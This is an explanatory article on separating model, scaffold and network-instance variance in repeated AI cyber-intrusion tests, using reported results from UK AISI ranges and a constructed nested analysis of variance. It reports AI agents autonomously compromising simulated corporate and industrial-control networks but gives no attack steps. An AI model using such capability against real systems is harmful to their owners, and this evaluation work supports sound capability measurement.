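# Separating model, scaffold and environment variance in repeated AI intrusion trials

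## What can differ between two runs of the same intrusion test

An AI intrusion test puts an agent, meaning a language model that can issue commands to a computer, inside a practice network and records how much of the network it takes over. Government institutes, universities and AI developers use these tests to judge how far an attacker could get using a model. The score often changes when they repeat a test, partly because of the model, partly because of the software that lets it act, and partly because of the particular copy of the network. Variance components analysis can estimate how much of the spread comes from each source, provided that the runs are designed so that the sources' effects can be separated.

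Two runs of one model on the same practice network commonly stall at different points. On a hypothetical attack path with 32 steps, one run might stall at step 14 and the other at step 22. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three runs on each of eight practice networks. On one network, the model took over a host in one run that it failed to take over in another, under the same settings. The paper also tested the model on 110 weaknesses in web applications. The model found 31 of these in at least one of three runs but only 17 in two or more, so nearly half of the 31 were found in only one run.

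### Ranges, runs, scaffolds and instances

A cyber range is a practice network for attack and defence exercises. It is larger than a capture-the-flag task, where the agent has to find one hidden string on a vulnerable server and is scored by string match. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its ranges. Physical servers run a hypervisor, the software that hosts virtual machines, and the virtual machines make up the network. A range built this way can include several operating systems, firewalls between segments, monitoring tools and hosts that lead nowhere.

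A *run* is one attempt by an agent at a task, from a clean start to a score. On the AgentCyberRange networks, a run ended when the agent stopped by itself, when it reached 500 actions, or when two hours had passed.

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that keeps its context, gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are examples. The research institute Epoch AI reports results on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench for each pairing of model and scaffold, because the scaffold can affect the score.

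Both the scaffold version and the scaffold seed can differ between runs. A *scaffold version* is one particular scaffold, such as Codex or Claude Code, which the evaluator chooses from the few that exist. A *scaffold seed* is the number that fixes a scaffold's own random choices, such as which prompt variant it sends or in what order it starts its sub-agents (helper copies of the model that each take a part of the work). A scaffold that makes no random choices has no seeds to vary. An evaluator may want to know whether one version does better than another, but seeds are of interest only for the spread they cause in the results.

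An *environment instance* is one provisioned copy of a test network or task environment, with its own settings, timing and state. Two instances built from the same design may still differ in many small ways.

### Where the two runs may have parted

Model sampling is the most obvious source of variation. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time by drawing from a probability distribution, and one early draw can send a run down another path. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model take the most probable token every time, but some variation can remain. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending one request 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 continued one way and 8 another. They differed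 because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. When the order was held constant, all 1,000 answers matched, though in a separate speed test the deterministic version took 42 seconds and the ordinary one 26. An intrusion run goes on for hundreds of actions, so a single different token can affect many later actions.

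The scaffold's behavior can also vary. Besides its seeds, it has rules for retrying failed calls and giving up on slow ones, and the events that trigger these rules differ from run to run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists seeds, retries and timeouts among the sources of variance in tests of agents, alongside plugin errors, unstable outside services and lenient scoring rules, and notes that most benchmarks quantify none of them.

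The network instance can differ in the most ways: its build, its addresses, when each service comes up, the background activity, and whatever an earlier run left behind. In AgentCyberRange, some hosts restart at intervals during the run, so a restart may remove the agent's foothold in one run but happen when the agent has no foothold in another. On selected ranges, an AI agent simulates a defender, watching for suspicious activity and reacting to it.

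The hardware an instance runs on can also affect the results. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same model, scaffold and tasks (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. Anthropic's engineers also observed anecdotally that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, but they did not measure this. If the effect is real, it would do the most harm in runs with a time limit. Runs of the model GLM-5.1 on the AgentCyberRange networks averaged 111 minutes against a limit of 120, so slower responses could plausibly prevent such a run from completing its last actions.

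Slow servers can also make one source of variance look like another. If an evaluator does all the runs on instance 1 on Monday and all the runs on instance 2 on Tuesday, any difference between the days will look exactly like a difference between the instances. Spreading the runs over several days, as Anthropic advises, averages out the noise, but the evaluator must also run every instance on every day to avoid mistaking that noise for an instance effect.

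### Nested and crossed, fixed and random

Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, a brief by analysts at the US Institute for Defense Analyses, uses the standard example of a farm trial to explain weapons testing. A researcher divides several fields into plots and sows one type of seed in each plot. Every type of seed grows in every field, so seed type and field are *crossed*, meaning that every level of one factor occurs with every level of the other. Each plot lies in only one field, so plots are *nested* in fields, meaning that each level of one factor occurs within a single level of the other.

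An intrusion test can have either layout. Here are eight runs arranged both ways.

| | Nested: new scaffold seeds for each instance | Crossed: the same scaffold versions on each instance |
|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | seed 101: runs 1, 2; seed 102: runs 3, 4 | version A: runs 1, 2; version B: runs 3, 4 |
| Instance 2 | seed 103: runs 5, 6; seed 104: runs 7, 8 | version A: runs 5, 6; version B: runs 7, 8 |

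In the crossed layout, the evaluator can compare A with B on the same instance and see whether A's lead over B depends on the instance (an interaction). The nested layout allows neither, but this matters little for random seeds because there is little to compare between them. Seeds can also be crossed if the evaluator reuses seeds 101 and 102 on instance 2.

AgentCyberRange ran each of its six models in only one scaffold, so models and scaffolds were not crossed. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all ran in Claude Code. The three models in Claude Code can be compared on equal terms. But GPT-5.5's lead over them reflects the combination of GPT-5.5 and Codex, and no analysis of these runs can determine how much of it is due to the model.

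The other distinction, between fixed and random effects, depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. A *fixed effect* belongs to a level that is of interest in itself and would be used again if the study were repeated, such as scaffold version A. A *random effect* belongs to a level that stands in for others like it, and a repeat would draw new ones. The defence analysts give the example of a radar on an unmanned aircraft, tested on six days within a month. Errors on the same day resembled each other because of the sea and weather. Those six days won't recur, so the analysts treat day as a random effect, which lets them apply the result to other days.

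Scaffold seeds and network instances should usually be modeled as random effects, and scaffold versions as fixed effects. Three versions, for example, are too few to estimate a variance with much precision, and it is hard to say what population they came from.

### A model with three levels

Suppose the evaluator builds several instances, draws fresh scaffold seeds for each, and makes several runs with each seed. The score of run *k* with seed *j* on instance *i* is then

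$$y_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + b_{j(i)} + e_{k(ij)}$$

Here μ is the mean over all instances, seeds and runs. The instance effect *a* is how far instance *i* lies above or below that mean. The scaffold effect *b* is the further shift from seed *j*, and the brackets in its subscript mean "within instance *i*". The residual *e* is the variation that remains when instance and seed stay the same. It comes mostly from model sampling, plus any timing accidents in that run.

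The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice every covariance. If the three effects are independent, the covariances are zero, and

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

Each term on the right is a *variance component*, the part of the total variance that comes from one source. The scaffold component in this nested model combines a seed's general tendency to help or harm with its particular fit with the instance. Only a crossed layout could separate these two effects. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, explains that for pass/fail scores the components add on the log-odds scale, with the chance variation of a binary result in addition.

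Suppose the mean is 18 steps and the variance components, in squared steps, are 9 for instances, 4 for scaffold seeds and 12 for runs. The total variance is 25, so single scores have a standard deviation of 5 steps. For the run that stalled at step 14, the instance effect might have been −2, the seed effect −1 and the residual −1. The score would also be 14 if the instance and seed were average and the residual were −4.

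Two runs on the same instance with different seeds share *a* and nothing else. Their covariance is therefore σ²ₐ, and dividing by the total variance gives their correlation, the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

With the invented numbers, the ICC is 9/25, or 0.36. It is the share of total variance that lies between groups, and also the correlation between two runs in the same group. Runs that also share the seed are more strongly correlated, with an ICC of (9 + 4)/25, or 0.52.

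How surprising the gap between steps 14 and 22 is therefore depends on the design. If the runs use separate instances, the difference between them has a variance of 2 × 25 = 50 and a standard deviation of 7.1 steps, so a gap of 8 is unremarkable. If they share an instance and seed, the standard deviation is only 4.9 steps, which makes the same gap more surprising.

None of this helps unless the design separates the terms. With one run per seed, the data contain only the sum of *b* and *e*. AgentCyberRange gives every run its own copy of the target and cleans up afterwards, which usefully prevents one run from affecting the next. But with one run per copy, the data contain only the sum of all three terms. A component is *identified* when the design lets the data determine it. Identifying all three components in this model takes at least two instances, at least two seeds on some of them, and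 at least two runs with some of the seeds. An analysis of variance can then estimate the components, though perhaps poorly.

### What the next dollar buys

An evaluator who wants a more precise mean can pay for more runs, more scaffold seeds or more instances. With *I* instances, *J* seeds on each and *K* runs per seed, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{IJK}$$

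Adding instances shrinks all three terms, but adding runs per seed shrinks only the last. The table uses the invented components to compare a 12-run design with each possible way of doubling it.

| Instances × seeds × runs | Total runs | Standard error of the mean, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 | 2.16 |
| 3 × 2 × 4 | 24 | 2.04 |
| 3 × 4 × 2 | 24 | 1.96 |
| 6 × 2 × 2 | 24 | 1.53 |

Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion with two levels, tasks and trials. When the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, dividing 400 runs among 100 tasks with 4 trials each gives a standard error 68% lower than dividing them among 10 tasks with 40 trials each.

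Their rule, to spread the runs over as many tasks as possible, assumes that a new task costs nothing beyond its runs, but a new network instance has a cost of its own. If every run gets a new seed, the best number of runs per instance is the square root of the product of two ratios: (cost of an instance / cost of a run) × (variance within instances / variance between them). With the invented variance components, an instance that costs as much as 3 runs should get about 2 runs, and one that costs as much as 20 should get about 6. This calculation doesn't apply to adding a second scaffold version, because that addresses a new question instead of making the answer to the original one more precise.

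Sometimes it is better to remove a source of variance than to average over it. Terminal-Bench's maintainers did this for version 4.0 by running the tasks with ample time, processing power and memory, then choosing limits loose enough not to affect the scores.

### Which networks a result speaks for

Suppose an evaluator makes 12 runs on a single instance, each with a new seed, and gets a mean of 18 steps. As an estimate for that instance, the mean has a variance of (4 + 12)/12 and a 95% interval of roughly ±2.3 steps. Using the same mean as an estimate for the class of networks the instance came from adds the full instance variance of 9 and widens the interval to roughly ±6.3 steps. The evaluator could not compute this second interval from these runs alone, because runs on one instance don't show how much instances differ.

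NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which presents the US standards institute's publication AI 800-3, makes this distinction for question-and-answer benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions, and its uncertainty intervals are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators have to state which one they are reporting, since neither is the correct measure in general.

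The second kind of claim requires a specified population of instances, because the environment variance, σ²ₐ, depends on which population is chosen. If the instances differ only in their addresses, σ²ₐ will probably be close to zero. If they differ in layout, software and defences, it may exceed every other component, even with the same model and scaffold. Anthropic's resource experiment comes close to demonstrating this. Scores stayed within the noise between the recommended resource limits and three times those limits, but were 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the recommended ones. A population of machines with one to three times the recommended limits would therefore show almost no variance due to resources, while one that also included unlimited machines would show some.

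An agent's intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) depends on which tasks it is tested on. GPT-4o with web search had an ICC of 0.304 on the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of research-style questions for AI assistants, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between repeated trials of the same question. Mustahsan and colleagues point out that a low ICC can mean that the agent is erratic or that the tasks are all about equally hard. The ICC alone isn't enough to distinguish these two explanations.

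A program that generates ranges defines a population of networks, since each range is a draw from whatever the program can produce. Ghanem objects that such programs tend to assemble networks from separate weaknesses and lose the story that connects them, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. AI agents can now do part of the building, but according to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), they don't replace expert design of the scenarios, and published results for AI defenders remain tied to particular scenarios. So the evaluator chooses between a well-defined but somewhat artificial population and a realistic network that is a sample of one.

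AISI took the second course. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step corporate range, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* limited its claim to small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems to which the attacker already has access. That description is sensible, but it rests on the evaluators' judgement, since the runs show only what happened on that one range. AISI can generalise more from its suite of smaller tasks. The uncertainty bands in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) come from resampling tasks as well as runs, which treats the tasks as draws from a population. AISI had only two ranges at the time, and its band for each model's progress on the corporate range spans the worst run to the best.

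## Ten attempts at a simulated corporate network

AISI calls its 32-step corporate range The Last Ones and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, at 16 steps.

A month later, AISI had results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. AISI had first reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and did not explain the change when it published the higher figure. The newer Mythos checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is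 speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT section.

Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, counting both the text the model read and the text it wrote. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reused AISI's data from The Last Ones for five models, with five runs each. The agent learned only whether it had completed the whole task. Otherwise the protocol was nearly identical to that of the paper's main experiment, which used one simple scaffold. In that scaffold, the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again. When the record grows too long, a summary replaces the older part.

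A run that fails within the 100-million-token budget may have been slow rather than stuck. McFadyen and colleagues treated a model as still improving if its average rose by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens between half the budget and the full budget. Three of the five models on The Last Ones met that threshold. But with five runs of 32 steps, one extra step late in one run raises the average by 0.6 points, or 2.1 points per tenfold increase, which is enough to change how a model is classed.

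### How far ten results narrow the success rate

If each run has the same chance *p* of finishing, independently of the others, the number of finishes follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval for *p* excludes values that make the observed count too unlikely. For 3 finishes in 10 runs, the interval is 7% to 65%. A model with a 7% success rate would finish three or more runs only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a 65% rate would finish three or fewer about as rarely.

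For 6 finishes in 10 attempts, the interval is 26–88%, so the intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints mostly overlap. GPT-5.5's interval barely changes, from 3–56% to 7–65%, when its finishes increase from 2 to 3.

Fisher's exact test compares two models directly, while checking whether their intervals overlap is a crude comparison. The newer Mythos checkpoint finished 6 of its 10 runs and the older one finished 3 of 10. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 runs succeed, and 62,120 of them split the successes 6 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would therefore occur 37% of the time (p = 0.37). With the older checkpoint at 3 of 10, the newer one would have needed to finish 9 of 10 to bring the p-value below 0.05.

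AISI had other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, including its results on Cooling Tower. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower and finished none, that comparison alone gives p = 0.21, but an exact test that combines the two ranges gives about 0.07. The evidence for an improvement would then be fairly suggestive, though the jump from 3 to 6 contributes less to it than it may appear to. By the same arithmetic, the newer checkpoint's scores of 6 of 10 on the corporate network and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower do not establish that Cooling Tower is harder.

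### What a min–max band shows

AISI's charts plot the average number of steps completed at each token budget, with a band around it from the worst single run to the best. The band is not a confidence interval for the average, though readers may well take it for one.

If an eleventh run is produced in the same way as the first ten, it has a 9 in 11 chance (82%) of landing inside the band between their lowest and highest results. It is equally likely to hold any rank among the eleven, and only the lowest and highest ranks fall outside the band. The chance is somewhat higher if runs can tie. With five initial runs instead of ten, it is 67%.

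Adding runs narrows a confidence interval for the average but can only widen a min–max band. For normally distributed scores, the expected distance between the worst and best run is 2.3 standard deviations with 5 runs, 3.1 with 10 and 3.5 with 15. This affects AISI's April chart, where Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that point. If the spread between runs stayed constant, their bands would shrink by about a third there just because ten runs had dropped out. AISI marks the change with a dashed line.

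The band also doesn't show how the runs are distributed between its edges. A band from step 10 to step 32 would look the same whether eight of the ten runs stalled early or eight nearly finished; only the average line would move. The band's width also doesn't show whether the runs varied because the networks differed or because of the model's sampling.

### Why one run per instance cannot split the variance

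Suppose every run gets a fresh instance of the range, drawn at random from some population, and that instance *i* gives the agent a chance θᵢ of finishing. Scaffold seeds can be part of the draw. These chances may vary a great deal, and their average over the population is *p*. Let *Y* be 1 for a finish and 0 for a failure. Before anyone knows which instance a run will get, its chance of finishing is

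$$\Pr(Y_i = 1) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_i] = p$$

Because the instances are independent and each hosts only one run, the ten results are independent as well. A particular sequence with *s* finishes has the probability

$$p^{s}(1-p)^{10-s}$$

Each result is a flip of a coin with bias *p*, and only the average of the θᵢ appears in this expression. Different populations with the same average therefore give the same distribution of results, so no statistical method can tell them apart.

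The variance behaves accordingly. It has a part between instances and a part within them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)] = p(1-p)$$

The variance between instances is E[θ²] − p², and the variance within them is p − E[θ²]. They add up to p − p², so for a fixed p, any increase in one is matched by an equal decrease in the other. The table shows both for three invented populations, each with an average success rate of 30%.

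| Chance of finishing | Variance between instances | Variance within instances | ICC | Chance of 3 finishes in 10 single runs | Chance that two runs on one instance both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every instance | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 27% | 9% |
| 10% on half the instances, 50% on the rest | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 27% | 13% |
| 100% on three instances in ten, 0% on the rest | 0.21 | 0 | 1 | 27% | 30% |

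The network copy makes no difference in the top row and completely determines the outcome in the bottom row. Ten single runs can't distinguish these cases, and ten thousand would only measure *p* more precisely. Two runs on the same copy share the same θ, so the chance that both finish is p² + Var(θ). This is why the last column differs between rows, and why paired runs can be used to estimate Var(θ).

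The exact interval of 7% to 65% assumed that every run had the same chance of finishing, but the proof shows that this assumption is unnecessary. If the instances are fresh and independent, the interval is valid for the population average even when some copies of the network are much easier than others.

In another exercise, AISI tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs, an average of nearly nine runs per model on each range if every model was tested on both. A design like this can show whether one model does relatively better on one range. But if every run had its own copy of a range, it could not show how those copies differ.

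McFadyen and colleagues do have repeated runs within groups for a different set of tests, 71 capture-the-flag tasks with five runs on each. This lets them separate whether a model can solve a task at all from how reliably it does so. They count a task as within reach if at least two of the five runs succeed, so that a single lucky success doesn't qualify. The rule is sensible, but a task that a model solves 30% of the time passes it in only 47% of cases. They left The Last Ones out of this analysis because it is a single task.

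### Step counts carry more information, but the same gap remains

Pass/fail scoring treats a failed run that reached step 28 the same as one that stopped at step 9. AISI's published averages can still be used to estimate a minimum for the spread between runs. Mythos Preview's earlier checkpoint averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 in total. The three finished runs account for 96 of these, at 32 steps each, which leaves an average of about 18 for the other seven. The gap between 18 and 32 implies a standard deviation of at least about 7 steps, and the true figure is higher if the seven unfinished runs differed among themselves, as they surely did.

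With a standard deviation of 7, ten runs give a 95% interval of about ±5 steps around the average of 22. Opus 4.6's average of 16 lies just outside this interval, but that average is also uncertain.

With one run per instance, an evaluator cannot tell how much of this spread comes from the instances and how much from the runs. A standard deviation of 7 steps means a variance of 49, of which 40 could come from the instances and 9 from the runs, or the reverse. If both effects are normally distributed, either split predicts the same distribution of scores. The total variance is also uncertain. For ten normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from 4.8 to 12.8 steps, though this is only a rough guide because no run can score above 32.

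To separate run variation from instance variation, recording how the instances differ is more useful than assuming a different distribution for each source, say a skewed one for runs and a symmetrical one for instances, because that assumption would determine the answer. If the evaluator finds in the logs that one service started late in half of the instances, they can estimate how a late start affects the results, even with only one run per instance. The remaining variation is still a mixture of run variation and unrecorded differences between instances.

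### Ten runs from one snapshot

A snapshot is a saved image of a machine or a whole network. Restoring the same snapshot before each of the ten runs gives the agent identical starting conditions. Every run then has the same chance of finishing, that snapshot's θ, and the number of finished runs follows a binomial distribution with that probability. The data contain no instance component of variance because every run uses the same instance.

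Repeated runs from one snapshot show whether outcomes vary when the network's starting state is fixed, which single runs on fresh instances can't show. If three of ten runs finish and seven fail, the variation must have arisen during the runs. In the case in the table's bottom row, ten runs from one snapshot would always give either 0 of 10 or 10 of 10.

The interval of 7% to 65% now applies only to that snapshot. In the middle row of the table, half the instances have a success rate of 10% and half have a rate of 50%. A thousand runs from one snapshot would produce a narrow interval around either 10% or 50%, which would exclude the population average of 30%.

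AISI did not state in its April or May post whether the ten attempts used fresh instances or one snapshot. Either way, the published result would be "3 of 10" with the same interval, but the interval would refer to different things. A sentence on how the evaluators provisioned the network would make clear which was used.

### When every run succeeds

By December 2026, AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* explains that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra finished 11 of its 12 runs and that an infrastructure problem cut the other one short. The older GPT-5.6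 Sol did not finish any of its runs.

The success rate remains uncertain even when every run succeeds. The exact confidence interval starts at 74% for 12 of 12 and at 72% for 11 of 11. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure lowers the start of its interval to 62%. Excluding that run is fair if the fault was unrelated to the agent, but long runs are more exposed to such faults, so routinely excluding interrupted runs may remove more of the slow ones.

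The pass/fail results no longer vary, but the times and costs do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Time or cost could therefore serve as the score when every run succeeds. Cost is probably better, since a busy server can lengthen a run without changing what the agent does.

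Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs with that median and minimum total at least 124 hours, but four days have only 96, so some runs must have overlapped. Presumably AISI ran several copies of the range at once. They may have been identical clones, in which case they would count as one instance for most purposes.

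All the copies probably had the same misconfigured router, which let the agent reach protected internal services from its starting machine. Both Astra models therefore began in a better position than AISI had intended. Diario TI adds that AISI's review of the range had missed the error. A fault present in every copy can raise every run's chance of success without adding to the spread between runs, so neither repeating the runs nor estimating variance components would have exposed this bias.

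Mathur reports that AISI will correct the network in the next version and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Starting position then becomes a fixed effect. If each model starts from both positions, AISI can measure how much the head start helped.

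## A constructed 24-run range experiment analysed by nested analysis of variance

With 24 runs, an evaluator can repeat both seeds and runs, and so estimate all three variance components. The experiment below is fictitious, and its scores were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The evaluator provisions six instances of a 32-step range, draws two fresh scaffold seeds for each instance, and makes two runs with each seed. Each run's score is the number of steps completed. The 24 runs take place in random order, so that slow days on the model's servers aren't mistaken for differences between instances.

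| Instance | First seed, two runs | Seed mean | Second seed, two runs | Seed mean | Instance mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21, 23 | 22 | 18, 14 | 16 | 19 |
| 2 | 22, 14 | 18 | 12, 14 | 13 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 20, 21 | 20.5 | 27, 20 | 23.5 | 22 |
| 4 | 15, 20 | 17.5 | 19, 16 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 17, 15 | 16 | 14, 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 6 | 22, 20 | 21 | 16, 22 | 19 | 20 |

The overall mean is 18.2 steps. The order of the two seeds on each instance is arbitrary. The first seed on instance 1 is unrelated to the first seed on instance 2, so there are 12 seeds in all. Montana State University's *Nested Designs and Nested Factorial Designs* describes an engineer who missed this point when she measured the strain in glass parts from five machines, each with its own four heads. She analysed the results as if the same four heads had worked on all five machines, when there were 20 heads. An evaluator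 who labels the seeds 1 and 2 on every instance can easily make the same mistake, because statistical software will treat seeds with the same label as the same seed.

### Splitting the sum of squares

Nested analysis of variance measures the spread at each level around the mean of the level above. With bars for means, the three sums of squares are

$$SS_{\text{inst}} = 4\sum_i (\bar y_i - \bar y)^2, \quad SS_{\text{seed}} = 2\sum_{i,j} (\bar y_{ij} - \bar y_i)^2, \quad SS_{\text{run}} = \sum_{i,j,k} (y_{ijk} - \bar y_{ij})^2$$

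The factors 4 and 2 appear because each instance mean averages four runs and each seed mean averages two. On instance 1, the seed means of 22 and 16 each lie 3 steps from the instance mean of 19, so they contribute 2 × (9 + 9) = 36 to the sum of squares for seeds. The runs that scored 21 and 23 each lie 1 step from their seed mean of 22, so they contribute 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum of squares for runs.

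The degrees of freedom of a sum of squares are the number of distances in it that can vary freely. The six instance means must average out to the overall mean, so any five determine the sixth, which leaves 5 degrees of freedom. The two seed means on an instance lie equally far from the instance mean on opposite sides, so each instance adds one degree of freedom, for a total of 6. Each of the 12 pairs of runs likewise adds one, for a total of 12. Dividing a sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives the mean square.

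| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 145.3 | 5 | 29 |
| Scaffold seeds within instances | 78 | 6 | 13 |
| Runs within seeds | 108 | 12 | 9 |
| Total | 331.3 | 23 | |

The mean square for instances is 29.07 before rounding. The calculations below use 29.

### What each mean square estimates

The instance means would differ even if all six instances were equally hard, because each instance has its own seeds and runs. The figures 29, 13 and 9 are therefore not the three variance components.

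Two runs with the same seed on the same instance differ only in their residuals, so the mean square for runs estimates the run variance alone. A seed mean averages two runs. Its variance around the instance's true level is therefore the seed variance plus half the run variance, and the factor of 2 in the sum of squares doubles this. An instance mean averages two seeds and four runs, so its variance is the instance variance plus half the seed variance plus a quarter of the run variance, which the factor of 4 multiplies by four. The *expected mean squares*, meaning the averages that the mean squares would approach over many repeats of the experiment, are therefore

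$$\mathbb{E}[MS_{\text{run}}] = \sigma_e^2$$

$$\mathbb{E}[MS_{\text{seed}}] = \sigma_e^2 + 2\sigma_b^2$$

$$\mathbb{E}[MS_{\text{inst}}] = \sigma_e^2 + 2\sigma_b^2 + 4\sigma_a^2$$

Each line contains everything in the line above it plus one new component. Subtracting neighbouring lines isolates that component, and putting the observed mean squares in place of the expected ones gives the estimates:

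$$\hat\sigma_e^2 = 9, \qquad \hat\sigma_b^2 = \frac{13 - 9}{2} = 2, \qquad \hat\sigma_a^2 = \frac{29 - 13}{4} = 4$$

The total variance is 15 squared steps. Instances account for 27% of it, scaffold seeds for 13% and runs for 60%. On these estimates, most of the variation between runs would remain even if the evaluator kept the same instance and seed.

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a real evaluation of voice agents, found a similar share for its upper level. It split the variance of each model's scores between scenarios and repeated trials within each scenario. Scenarios accounted for 27–31% of the variance in task completion, depending on the model, but almost none of the variance in some other measures. Where an AI judge assigned the score, *EVA-Bench* also repeated the judging and added a level for it. Without that level, the judge's inconsistency would have counted as variation between trials.

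### The standard error of the mean

With these estimates, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{4}{6} + \frac{2}{12} + \frac{9}{24} = 1.21$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance, 1.10 steps. In a balanced nested design, the variance can always be computed more simply as the mean square for instances divided by the total number of runs, here 29/24. Clustering the standard errors by instance gives almost the same result on these data and does not require splitting the variance into components.

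Treating the 24 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.77, which is their standard deviation, 3.80, divided by the square root of 24. This is too small because runs on the same instance resemble each other. The 24 runs estimate the mean about as precisely as 12 independent runs would.

The 95% interval widens even more, because the correct standard error is estimated from only six instance means. With 5 degrees of freedom, the interval is 18.2 ± 2.8 steps, compared with ±1.6 when the grouping is ignored.

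### Testing whether the upper levels matter

If scaffold seeds made no difference, the mean squares for seeds and runs would have the same expected value, and their ratio would usually be close to 1. The ratio is 13/9 = 1.44. With 6 and 12 degrees of freedom, it would have to exceed 3.00 to be significant at the 5% level, assuming normally distributed effects.

Dividing the mean square for instances by the mean square for seeds gives F = 29/13 = 2.23 on 5 and 6 degrees of freedom, below the critical value of 4.39. The p-values are 0.28 for seeds and 0.18 for instances, so neither component is distinguishable from zero.

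Dividing the instance mean square by the run mean square would have given a different answer. That ratio is 3.22, just above its critical value of 3.11, so the difference between instances would appear significant (p = 0.045). But the instance mean square includes seed variation as well as run variation, so it can be large even when all the instances are equally hard. The run mean square is the right denominator only if seeds are a fixed effect, which would limit the conclusion to the 12 seeds in the test.

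Software does not always use the correct denominator for the F ratio. Montana State University's SAS output for the engineer's data first tests machines against measurement error, which gives a ratio of 1.05. The correct test, against heads, appears only in a second table and gives a ratio of 0.60.

A nonsignificant result from 24 runs is weak evidence that the instances are alike. If the true variance components were 4, 2 and 9, the test for instances would reach significance in about 22% of repeated experiments and the test for seeds in about 13%.

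### Why the run variance is the best determined

The design identifies all three components but estimates them with very different precision. *Random and Mixed Effects Macros for MacAnova* (Oehlert, 1998) gives a formula for the sampling variance of each estimate. The standard errors in the last column are the square roots of these variances.

| Component | Estimate | Share of total | Standard error |
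|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 4 | 27% | 5.0 |
| Scaffold seeds | 2 | 13% | 4.2 |
| Runs | 9 | 60% | 3.7 |

Only the run variance is clearly larger than its standard error. It comes from a single mean square with 12 degrees of freedom, the most in the table. Each of the other estimates is a difference between two mean squares, so it has the sampling error of both. The uncertainty of the instance estimate comes mainly from the instance mean square, which has only 5 degrees of freedom.

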